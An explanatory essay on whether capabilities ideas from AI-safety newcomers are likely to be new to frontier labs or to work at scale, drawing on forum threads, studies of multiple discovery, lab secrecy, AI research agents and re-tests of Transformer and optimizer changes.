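# How often are newcomers' AI capabilities ideas new or useful to frontier labs?

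## What has to be true for a newcomer's idea to matter to a frontier lab?

A capabilities idea is a proposal that, if it worked, would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train or run. Examples include a better way of ordering training data and a way to get more computation from the same chips. People who study AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) sometimes come up with such ideas by accident, because it is hard to think about making a system safe without thinking about how it works. Many of them hesitate to share these ideas because they believe faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe.

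The hesitation is most awkward for newcomers, meaning people who have no research record in machine learning and no access to a frontier lab's internal work. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They publish only part of what they learn, so a newcomer has few ways to check whether an idea is original or whether it works.

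One member of LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the public discussion of alignment, posted about what to do with an idea for getting existing AI systems to interact with the world in a more humanlike way, without any new architecture. The writer did not want to publish the idea in case it really was an advance, but doubted that it was, and expected anyone working in the field to reply that they had tried it and nothing interesting had happened. The writer listed some options: publish the idea on the forum, tell a friend closer to AI research, send an excited email to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI), do whatever the chatbot Claude advised, spend a week or more working out how to test it, forget about it, or do something else.

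One respondent said testing the idea was the best option in principle but a lot to ask for something so speculative. The same respondent said doing nothing was a default no one could be blamed for, and warned that a knowledgeable friend would probably help less than the writer hoped, because no one person knows everything the field has tried. Another pointed out that people who stay silent never find out whether their silence mattered. The writer told a friend and then let the idea go. The thread contains no test of the idea, so it doesn't show whether the idea was good, and many such episodes probably end the same way.

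Another person asked a bolder version of the question on LessWrong. They believed that an architecture combining current techniques could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) within 3 to 5 years. They conceded that it might well not be feasible, and leaned towards discussing it only in private with people in AI safety. One respondent said that the idea was probably wrong and that someone else had probably had it anyway. They guessed that at least 95 percent of the people who had it would do nothing, but said that sooner or later one of them would act. Another respondent argued that anyone unable to build the system was not at the top of the field, so the architecture was unlikely to be correct and could safely be published. A third kept similar thoughts private, reasoning that sharing had only a downside because a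 correct idea would hasten AGI and an incorrect one would change nothing.

The reassuring view is that labs already know nearly everything a newcomer is likely to think of, and that the rest either won't work or is too vague and untested to act on. The cautious view is that this may well be true of the typical idea but is still a poor guide to how to act, because a rare real insight could reach a lab and nobody could then take it back.

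Sharing ideas has benefits as well as risks, contrary to the argument that it has only a downside. A newcomer who never describes or tests an idea never learns why it fails, and may go on overrating it. Alignment researchers who stop discussing how models work can no longer correct one another. How much weight the risk deserves against these benefits depends on its size, and a one-in-ten chance calls for different behaviour from a one-in-a-million chance.

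The usual way to estimate a chance like this is to start with a base rate, which is how often something is true across a class of similar cases, before looking at the details of any one case. Choosing that class, called the reference class, is the hard part. A newcomer's idea belongs to many classes at once, including ideas that people post on forums, ideas in machine learning papers and ideas that lab employees bring to their colleagues, and there is no reason to expect the same share of useful ideas in each. Newcomers are particularly easy to confuse with outsiders, a wider group that includes everyone a frontier lab does not employ. A professor with twenty years of publications and a student who began reading about neural networks last month are both outsiders, but only the student is a newcomer, so a list of inventions that came out of universities is weak evidence about what the student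 will produce.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. As Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* (2020) explains, this definition covers both a spoiler that ruins a novel for one reader and the blueprint for a nuclear weapon, although some people use the term only for information that harms whoever learns it. Writers on alignment have since adopted the word "exfohazard" for information that harms the world if it spreads, while many others still use "infohazard" for both. A capabilities idea would be an exfohazard, because knowing it does not harm the newcomer. Bostrom's definition excludes capabilities ideas that do not work, because it covers only true information, but the person who has such an idea usually cannot tell whether it works.

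### Four conditions

For a newcomer's idea to make a difference, four things have to hold. The lab must not already have the idea. The idea must work at scale, which means that it still helps in models near the size and training budget of a frontier model. Disclosure must lead to uptake: someone at the lab has to notice the idea, test it and use it because a person outside made it known. And the lab must end up with a working version earlier than it would have otherwise. Multiplied together, these give the expected effect of disclosing the idea:

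**Expected effect = P(new) × P(works, given new) × P(uptake, given new and working) × time brought forward**

P stands for probability. The last term is the average length of time in cases where the other conditions hold, so the product is an expected number of days or months. If any term is close to zero, the product is small.

An idea counts as new only if nobody at the lab has thought of it, so an idea the lab tried two years ago and dropped is not new. An idea can also be new to one lab but not another, because OpenAI may privately know something that Google DeepMind doesn't. Strictly speaking, then, the formula applies to one lab at a time.

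The chance that an idea works has to be estimated among ideas that are new to the lab, and it will often be lower there than among ideas in general. Specialists look hardest where they expect results, so they tend to find the good ideas that are easy to reach before anyone else does, and a smaller share of the remaining ideas work. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 ideas work, and that a lab already has 9 of those 10 and 51 of the 90 that fail. Forty ideas are then new to the lab, and only one of them works. Multiplying the overall share of new ideas (40 percent) by the overall share of working ones (10 percent) would give four new working ideas instead of one. Conceivably, though, new ideas could be more likely to work than ideas in general. If the labs share a blind spot, the ideas they have missed might include an unusual number of good ones, and a person trained elsewhere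 might be well placed to see them.

Uptake depends on both of the earlier conditions, whether the idea works and whether it is new. A lab that tests an unworkable proposal will normally drop it, whereas a good result gives the staff a reason to continue. Newness can make uptake less likely. The lab's own researchers may not have thought of an idea because it looks wrong at first or belongs to an unfashionable line of work, and the same reason may keep them from taking it seriously when a stranger describes it, even if it is correct.

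The time brought forward is how much sooner the lab has a working version because of the disclosure. It too depends on prior work. If a newcomer reached the idea by combining two recent public papers, other readers of those papers may reach it within weeks. Labs that have missed an idea for years might have kept missing it for longer. Since the formula counts only time, it gives a month's head start the same weight whether the idea is a tiny saving in computing cost or a major advance, so a judgement about harm has to account for the size of the advance separately.

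Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks to humanity's survival, proposed a simpler forerunner of this scheme in *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* (2020). It rates information by "potency" and "counterfactual rarity". Potency is how large an effect the information could have, counting how many people it would affect, how strongly and for how long. Counterfactual rarity is how few people already know the information or will soon learn it anyway. The group advises against worrying about information with low potency. When potency is high but rarity is low, it recommends working on how people use the information, since hiding it would achieve little. It advises seriously considering secrecy only when both are high.

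Counterfactual rarity roughly corresponds to newness and time brought forward, and an idea has to work before it can be potent. The heuristic doesn't separately account for uptake. That omission makes sense for the sequence of a virus, because anyone able to use it can do harm with it, but it matters a good deal for an untested suggestion about training language models, because a lab has to spend staff time and computing power before it gets any benefit. The heuristic is also harder for a newcomer to apply than it looks, because potency depends on results from large experiments and rarity depends on what the labs know in private, and a newcomer has access to neither.

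The four-part formula omits what Bostrom calls the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already "known". He reasoned that someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search, and a pointer to the promising ones shortens the search. Labs also have many possibilities to search. If an idea has sat untried on a lab's internal list for a year, the formula treats it as known and gives its disclosure no effect, yet a persuasive public post might move it up the list. The effect is likely to be small, though not zero, when the post contains no experimental results, because the lab would gain little reason to change its priorities.

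### "Already known" and "useless"

Nobody has measured the product of these terms, or come close. A researcher would need a fair sample of newcomers' ideas, including ones they never told anyone about. They would then have to compare the sample with the labs' confidential records, test the new ideas on very large models, track what happened after disclosure, and estimate when each lab would have found the ideas on its own. There is only partial evidence on the separate terms, and most of it concerns people unlike newcomers and ideas unlike theirs.

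The reassurance that newcomers usually hear confuses two of those terms. "The labs already know it" is a claim about newness, and the evidence for it would come from what labs hold in private and how often separate groups arrive at the same idea. "It won't work" is a claim about how ideas perform in tests, so the evidence would be how often they fail. Evidence for one claim does not support the other, and to some extent counts against it, because a lab is more likely to have already found an idea if the idea is good. An idea that one lab already has can still help a rival that lacks it, whereas an idea that does not work helps no one.

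*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the LessWrong writer eggsyntax, is a recent statement of the "it won't work" reassurance. It addresses people who believe they have made a discovery with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and it lists having no peer-reviewed publications in the area as a typical sign of a mistake. According to eggsyntax, far more people have fooled themselves in this way than have made real breakthroughs, and most new scientific ideas are wrong anyway. The post gives no counts. Many of the people it addresses have also been misled by a chatbot's praise, whereas the LessWrong member expected to hear that experts had already tried the idea. In a comment under the post, eggsyntax allowed that nobody can rule out real breakthroughs in advance. The post gives a newcomer good reason to expect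 to be wrong, but it doesn't address whether a lab would already have the ideas that turn out to be right.

A lab may already know a newcomer's idea. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* is a digest by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future. It includes the argument that if someone without technical expertise in a field needed only a day to develop an idea about a catastrophic risk, experts have probably had the idea too and think it trivial or unthreatening. One annotator suggested that the experts might instead have recognised the danger and agreed to keep quiet, but thought this less plausible in a field with many people. The digest also warns against assuming that a fact is widely known in practice just because one knows it or anyone could look it up.

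Another objection in the digest is that the general idea may carry most of the danger. Seeing that something is possible in principle can be harder than working out the details, and a typical criminal or terrorist might learn from others something he would never have thought of alone. This is a serious point about biological weapons, the subject of much of that literature. It applies poorly to frontier labs, which employ skilled people to look for improvements and are much less likely than a lone criminal to have missed something simple. The general idea is also a smaller part of the work in machine learning, where plausible suggestions are plentiful and the expensive step is testing which ones work in large models.

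## How likely is it that the labs already have the idea?

If a newcomer's idea fits in a sentence or two, somebody at a frontier lab has probably already thought of it. This is much less likely for a specific method with the details worked out. Nobody outside the labs can confirm either judgement in a given case, so both rest on what experienced researchers remember and on studies of how often scientists duplicate one another's work.

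The AI safety researcher Davidad has given the estimate that comes closest to an answer. In remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in December 2024, he said that when he has an idea, somebody in at least one top lab has the same idea by the next quarter, and somebody in academia or open source publishes it within one to two years. He did not think this made it pointless to keep capabilities ideas private.

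Newcomers are usually told that the labs already have their ideas, but Davidad did not claim that the labs had his when he thought of them. His estimate therefore helps show both whether an idea is new and how much sooner a lab would learn of it from an outsider. If a lab would have had the idea within three months anyway, hearing it from an outsider saves about three months, assuming the lab would act on it. A rival lab could gain more, since it might otherwise have waited a year or two for the idea to be published.

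The estimate may be biased, and it may not apply to newcomers. Davidad would tend to hear, through a paper or a colleague, when a lab had the same idea as him, but he would seldom hear that no lab had thought of it. He would therefore remember more matches than misses even if misses were common. He is also an expert who reads much of what lab researchers read, so his ideas should match theirs unusually often. A newcomer's idea might be simpler, in which case the labs probably had it long ago, or too odd for an expert to have considered.

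Mowshowitz was not persuaded that the labs already had his own ideas. He thought people often fail to pursue an idea until something draws their attention to it, and that some of his might never occur to anyone else. He conceded that many of them probably seem undiscovered only because they don't work, and that most people will not have valuable insights in this area.

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher who had moved into alignment, said in August 2023 that he had many times heard people describe their ideas as extremely "infohazardous" and likely to advance capabilities. When he later learned what an idea was, the person had reinvented something that had been in the machine learning literature for several years, with very mixed evidence that it worked. He thought the secrecy was partly to blame, because someone who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to spend days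 searching the literature for it, and so doesn't find the earlier work.

Millidge gave no count, and he could judge only the ideas that people eventually told him about. Like Davidad, he was an experienced researcher reporting from memory. His account still raises the estimate more than Davidad's does, because every lab has access to ideas that have been in print for years. Most of the people he heard from had already spent time in the alignment field, and newcomers probably miss published precedents more often.

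### Why an empty search is weak evidence

Millidge argued that when newcomers find no papers on their idea, this is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody has tried it. Researchers can rarely publish negative results, so a student whose simple idea fails usually moves on without writing it up. Apparent gaps in the literature are often, in his words, "dead-zones of failed PhD projects".

Suppose that out of 100 simple ideas, researchers have published 20, tried another 60 and dropped them without publishing, and never tried the remaining 20. A search will find only the 20 published ones. The other 80 will look untried, even though 60 of them have already failed.

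Other researchers have made the same complaint about the field. *Position* (2024) urges machine learning researchers to publish their negative results and warns that people will otherwise keep repeating similar experiments. It compares the research community to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured how often rejected papers reappear elsewhere, using 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The conference rejected 24,900 of them, and 71.2 percent of those never reappeared in any index Huang checked. Some may have resurfaced under a new title, since Huang matched papers to an outside database by title. But the figure covers only finished papers, and an idea that someone abandons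 after a week of poor results leaves even less of a trace.

However, an idea that vanished from the literature after rejection could still be good. The rejected papers that did reappear scored about the same as accepted papers on Huang's measure of how far a paper redirects later research, and some of those that never reappeared were presumably sound but unlucky with reviewers.

Millidge's argument is also stronger evidence that an idea won't work than that a lab already has it. A student may try an idea and fail without anyone at OpenAI hearing of it, although labs hire many former students, who remember what they tried. His broader point is more relevant to whether an idea is new. Far more people have worked on making AI capable than on making it safe, and for far longer, so he expects few easy improvements to be left. He compares capabilities research to an efficient market, in which bargains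 rarely last.

### How often scientists duplicate one another

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of scientists independently making the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such discoveries "multiples" and suggested that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are studying the problem.

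*Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that he had gone further two years earlier, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One of his examples was the physicist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

Merton's conditions fit research on language models well, because much of the knowledge is public, the tools are common and many people want the same improvements. *Position* gives an older example from machine learning, the image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG, which two groups developed independently at about the same time.

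A list of multiples can't show how often discoveries are multiples, though, because it leaves out those that only one person made. Merton pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem without solving it, so they can't say how many people must try before a discovery becomes likely.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) counted duplicate projects in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require structural biologists to deposit each result in a shared database before publication, and the database hides the result until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which separate teams had deposited the same molecule before any of them could see a competitor's work. They found 1,611 such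 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 percent. They estimated that a team's chance of losing a race between submission and publication was about 3 percent.

They also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would beat them, and the estimate was 27 percent, nine times the actual rate. The biologists were this far off even about their own field, which is another reason to discount testimony like Davidad's.

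The chance that a lab already has a newcomer's idea should be much higher than 3 percent, because Hill and Stein counted only teams that had finished the same project within the same few months. Their main count leaves out rivals who gave up and rivals who had the idea but never did the work, although an idea that a lab has dropped still isn't new to it. However, a protein's shape is a question with one right answer, so two teams working on the same protein will produce nearly the same result, while two teams trying to make a language model cheaper to train may do quite different things, which would make overlap less likely.

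The economist Matt Clancy collected similar figures from elsewhere in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already anticipated their current project. Clancy inferred that the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Overlap was far rarer among patents, where he estimated that at most 0.02 percent of successful US applications led to a ruling in a dispute over who had invented something first.

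Clancy then asked how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if the person who had it did nothing. If the chance that someone else publishes it is a constant *p* each year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. That is 54 to 67 percent if *p* is 2 to 3 percent, and 12 percent if *p* is 10 percent.

Clancy suggests that something like the higher rate may apply to ideas whose importance is clear in advance, because they attract many more researchers. Evidence from structural biology supports him. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that the projects with the highest potential draw the most competitors, and Clancy notes that the most popular group of proteins in their data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Few people work on an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and it may go undiscovered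 for decades.

For most newcomers, this raises the estimated likelihood that labs already have the idea. People who worry about having had a dangerous idea can usually explain why it would make AI better, and if a newcomer can see the benefit, researchers whose job is to find improvements probably can too. Labs are most likely to have missed ideas that look unpromising to specialists, but a newcomer would rarely see such an idea as a dangerous breakthrough either.

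Measurements from machine learning itself are scarce and hard to interpret. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, devised a way to detect simultaneous discoveries from citations, assuming that later researchers will use two papers similarly if both contain the same discovery. They checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and confirmed 64, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one finding over several publications.

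Huang applied the method to the ICLR papers and found 483,809 similar-looking pairs. After further filtering, 162 remained, and only four of those were on the same topic. Huang concluded that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. One explanation Huang offers is that AI researchers post their papers online months before a conference, so anyone working on the same idea sees the first paper, cites it and changes course. Their work then counts as a follow-up instead of an independent discovery. The filtering also removed nearly every pair in which either paper had few citations, which would have excluded most duplicates of ordinary ideas. Huang's result should therefore lower the estimate only slightly.

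*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison. It used a language model to compare 2026 papers in four areas of machine learning, each with the five most similar other papers from that year in its area. Between 19 and 28 percent of the papers shared a research problem with at least one of the five, but only 4 to 7 percent shared an approach. These figures probably understate how often researchers have the same idea, because those who find that a rival got there first tend to change or drop their project, and because each paper was compared with only five others.

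Loose and specific ideas should be treated differently mainly because of the gap between problems and approaches. "Get the model to notice its own mistakes" is little more than a problem, and many people are working on it. A particular formula for rewarding the model when it notices a mistake is an approach, and somebody else is much less likely to have chosen the same formula. Judging by the public description, the LessWrong member who wanted AI systems to interact with the world in a more humanlike way had a loose idea. Newcomers seldom have the experience to make such an idea specific, so the typical newcomer's idea is more likely to be known already than these percentages alone would suggest.

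### What the labs keep to themselves

All this matters more because newcomers can't look up what the labs know, and labs have been disclosing less about their work. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and the most capable models are now the least transparent. For several of their largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, dataset size or training duration. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also describes an industry that withholds key information.

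The labs are also publishing fewer research papers. The blog Roughly Daily pointed to a news story in the journal *Science* headlined "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research". In June 2026 the technology journalist Laura Bratton reported in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski was encouraging academics to publish more open research because frontier companies were cutting back on theirs.

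The labs also have models that outsiders cannot examine. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, the public could not yet use it, and well-informed people disagreed about how it worked. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, guessed that it searched through and evaluated possible lines of reasoning, as game-playing programs do with moves. Another commentator was fairly sure that it differed from its predecessor, o1, only in its training data. Davidad said that o1 did no such search and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether o3 did. A newcomer who thought of adding that kind of search to a language model could not have found out that month whether OpenAI was already doing it.

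Because labs keep some of their findings secret, the best estimate of how much they already know is higher than one based only on their publications. They can read everything that academics and hobbyists publish, while academics and hobbyists see only part of what the labs learn, so a lab's knowledge includes most public ideas and an unknown number of private ones. Historical cases of scientific isolation are a limited guide here, because in those cases neither side could easily read the other's work. For example, Clancy describes how research on the two sides of the First World War diverged once they stopped receiving each other's journals, and how an American mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

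The historical cases more closely resemble the labs' relations with one another. The labs keep secrets from each other, so it is more likely that only some of them have a given idea, although researchers who change jobs carry some knowledge with them. Davidad's estimate allows for this, because he expected a match in at least one lab, not necessarily in all of them.

Secrecy makes it easier for a newcomer to overrate an idea, because a search of public papers can find nothing even when labs have already tested it. The newcomer also cannot confirm that the labs have the idea. Employees who recognise it are usually not free to say so, and a friend who says the labs must already have it is guessing, even if the guess is sensible. Secrecy should therefore raise the newcomer's estimate of the chance that labs already have the idea, but also make the newcomer less sure of that estimate.

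### Ideas from AI systems

Zhong and colleagues report that frontier labs are making growing use of "AI scientists", systems that can propose research ideas, run the experiments and write up the results. These systems let a lab try ideas that no employee would have thought worth a week's work, so the lab is more likely to have already tried any simple suggestion. How much more likely depends on whether the systems propose a wide range of ideas or keep proposing similar ones. The labs have published little about that, so most of the evidence comes from systems that outside researchers have built or tested.

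Zhong and colleagues ran the largest such test. They gave six language models papers published through 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 percent as well as the human papers matched one another. The models often chose problems that people were working on but rarely arrived at the same approach.

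The models also repeated themselves. The researchers scored each set of proposals for variety on a scale where 100 would mean that no proposal had anything in common with its closest neighbours. Human papers scored 84 to 88, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13 to 19 when it chose its own topics. Assigning topics raised scores a great deal, and one model came within half a point of the human score in one area, but none reached it. When the researchers made some sets up to 17 times larger, the match with human ideas rose slowly and then levelled off well below the human level.

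These results suggest that a lab could use AI to generate a very large number of ideas and still miss a specific method that a person thought of. But the results come from small and mid-sized models that worked from published papers and ran no experiments. A lab's strongest internal model, with access to years of private results, may search much better, so these results don't show how much the best systems have covered.

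AI systems seem more thorough with small variations on known methods. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents build on one another's papers. Its developers inspected the output and found that some of the better-performing discoveries had novel elements but were mainly modifications of existing algorithms. Many newcomers' ideas also change one part of a technique that works, and automated research is most likely to have reached those ideas already.

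AI systems have occasionally had a more original idea before a person published it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case involving The AI Scientist, an automated research system that the company Sakana AI developed with two universities. One of the system's more creative proposals concerned grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. Months later, human researchers published effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better execution. This is a single anecdote from people who worked on the system, so it only slightly raises the estimated likelihood that labs already have a newcomer's idea.

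People who use the same AI model can also arrive at the same idea. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two quantum cryptography papers submitted on the same day in 2026. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote one, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the other. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a research institute earlier that month, and both teams had put it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which supplied the core ideas of both proofs. Just before posting, Ananth recognised the model's first proposed construction. Other researchers had published essentially the same one earlier that year, and the new work added a proof that it offered stronger security.

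The two teams converged partly because they began from the same question. Newcomers often begin from the same questions as everyone else, and many now develop their ideas in conversation with a chatbot. Lab employees can ask the same model, or a better one, those same questions, so an idea that came largely from a chatbot is more likely than most to be known already.

AI also shortens the time an idea stays new. One respondent in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of mathematicians, had seen collaborators' papers "killed by concurrent AI work" and had become afraid to share unfinished research. Ragavan told Scientific American that his idea went from its first form to a finished paper in barely two weeks. Ideas about capabilities will not move quite that fast, because methods for training AI need expensive experiments and are harder to check than mathematical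 proofs. But a lab that lacks an idea is more likely now than a few years ago to reach it soon without help, so disclosing the idea could save the lab less time.

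## How often does a plausible idea work when it is tested at scale?

Even an idea that no lab has had is useful only if it works, and most ideas fail. The best available comparison for newcomers' ideas is trained researchers' ideas. When other groups re-tested published changes to language model design, between one in twenty and a little over one in three helped, depending on how strictly one counts. Those ideas had already worked in their inventors' own tests. A defensible estimate of the chance that a newcomer's untested idea works is much lower, between about one in a thousand and one in twenty.

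Even these figures are based on a generous definition of "works", because they count any gain that remains in a larger model, and most such gains are small.

### Re-tests of published ideas

The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers proposed many changes to it after its introduction in 2017, but few caught on. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) investigated why by rebuilding dozens of these changes in a single codebase at Google. The team compared each one with a nearly standard Transformer of 223 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. With a few exceptions, they used the same training settings and matched either the number of parameters or the amount of computation. They then tested the models on language understanding,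 summarisation, question answering and translation.

Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished training with a lower loss than the standard model. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Eight of those 15 had extra parameters. The other seven matched the standard model in parameters and computation, but five of them were versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, which is a small change to the formula inside each layer. The success rate is 29 percent if all 15 count as successes, or 14 percent if only those seven do.

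Narang and colleagues checked whether their own mistakes might explain the failures. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the rebuilt version was correct. They also tried 25 different configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed disappointingly, to see if they could improve it. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best still had a higher loss than the standard model (2.265 against 2.182).

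They favored the explanation that an improvement often depends on details of the code in which its inventors developed it. Several of the changes that did help came from the same codebase they used for their tests. A good result may therefore not carry over when a lab tries an outsider's idea in its own code.

But the few successes mattered a good deal. One kind of gated linear unit and a simpler way of normalising values inside the network are now standard in open models such as Meta's Llama. The two lowest losses came from mixture-of-experts designs, which send each piece of text through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. Several of today's large models use these designs.

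Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise five years later with newer ideas and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Nearly all of the changes came with a published claim of improvement. The researchers scored the models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning because loss alone can mislead. Two of the changes raised the loss by only 2 to 3 percent but lowered the average test score by 6 and 16 percentage points. The researchers also trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varied by chance.

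Of the 19 changes, six raised the score by more than luck would easily explain, six lowered it by more than that, and seven made no clear difference. A lucky result or two is to be expected in 19 comparisons, and only two of the six gains held up after a statistical correction for this. The larger gain was 0.9 points on the average score. The other came from a design called HybridNorm, but training broke down in all three attempts to use it at 3 billion parameters. If HybridNorm is counted as a failure, one change out of 19 succeeded, or 5 percent.

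That standard is probably too strict, because a correction designed to reject false gains will also reject small real ones. Zhao and colleagues trained seven of the more promising changes to completion at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. If all seven gains are real, the success rate is 37 percent. But they trained each model only once at that size, including the standard one, so an unlucky run of the standard model would have made all seven changes look better than they are. The success rate could also be too low, because the researchers didn't adjust the training settings to suit each change, and two of the failures were designs whose inventors had reported benefits in much larger models.

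Claims about training methods have held up somewhat better, but they shrink. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data, and the usual choice for language models has been one called AdamW. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternatives with AdamW in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and took care to find good settings for each optimizer separately. They measured speed by the amount of training data (*D*) that each optimizer needed to reach the same loss:

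**Speedup = *D* needed by AdamW ÷ *D* needed by the new optimizer**

None of the ten achieved a speedup above 1.4. Four optimizers that treat the parameters as whole matrices, including Muon, reached about 1.3 in models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, the speedup of the best ones fell to about 1.1, and their models no longer did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Several of these ideas did beat a fair competitor, but the gain at 1.2 billion parameters was about 10 percent, compared with the doubling of speed claimed in the original papers.

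Methods for improving a model after its main training have had similar trouble. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-tested five techniques for getting language models to make fewer false statements. The released model for one technique did better than the model it was built from, as the technique's inventors had reported. Another technique, rebuilt for the re-test with four of its five original training stages, improved results on only two of four datasets, and its gains were on average a fraction of the published size.

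### Why the gains disappear

A common cause is that the new method was compared with a poorly tuned standard one. A researcher who invents a training method spends time finding the settings that suit it, but may run the standard method with settings copied from an old paper. Wen, Hall and colleagues looked at a recipe that many optimizer papers had borrowed from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is. A new optimizer that seemed to double the speed might therefore only have matched a properly tuned AdamW.

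Giving both methods the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either, because different methods need different settings. For example, the best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

This problem is worst in the small models that an individual can afford. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. They also tested how many combinations a researcher must try at each size to predict the loss of larger models from that of small ones. They could not fit a reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations. The trend was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

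A newcomer who compares an idea with the standard method in a few small runs will therefore learn very little. But newcomers can test more thoroughly, because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU).

Uneven tuning can also make a good idea look bad. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on Muon in a public speed-training competition. The later record-setting programs were tuned so closely to Muon that a different optimizer could hardly beat them without extensive tuning of its own. The measured success rates may therefore be somewhat too low, particularly in studies that tested every idea with the standard model's settings.

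Other gains are real in a small model but fade in a larger one. Researchers describe this with a compute multiplier, which *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) defines as the computation the old design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation the new design needs. A multiplier of 1.4 in a small model doesn't help a frontier lab if it falls to 1 at the lab's scale. One likely reason multipliers fall is that large models are easier to tune, so they benefit less from a method that mainly makes training less sensitive to tuning. A design can also have a weakness that appears only in larger models. With HybridNorm, for example, the variation in a network's internal values grows from layer to layer, and Zhao and colleagues found that training stayed stable with 24 layers but not with 28.

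Some gains grow with scale instead, including the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced and the gains from mixture-of-experts. A small test can undervalue such an idea, and even careful researchers can get the direction wrong. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted from their runs at up to 1.2 billion parameters that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

Later results for Muon have been better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified version kept a speedup of 20 to 30 percent at 1.2 billion parameters and still reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion, although the researchers chose the settings for the larger run by hand. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon holds up better than AdamW when each training step processes a very large batch of data. Large batches let a developer spread the work over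 more chips, a benefit that would not show up in a test on one or two chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, two large Chinese models, among those trained with Muon or a variant of it.

An idea can also duplicate something that the lab's model already does. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested 16 combinations of five published improvements in a small model, running each combination twice. One of the five was a gate that filters the output of the attention layers, the parts of a Transformer that relate words to one another. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when it was added on its own to the standard model without increasing the model's size, but it made no measurable difference on average across the combinations with other improvements.

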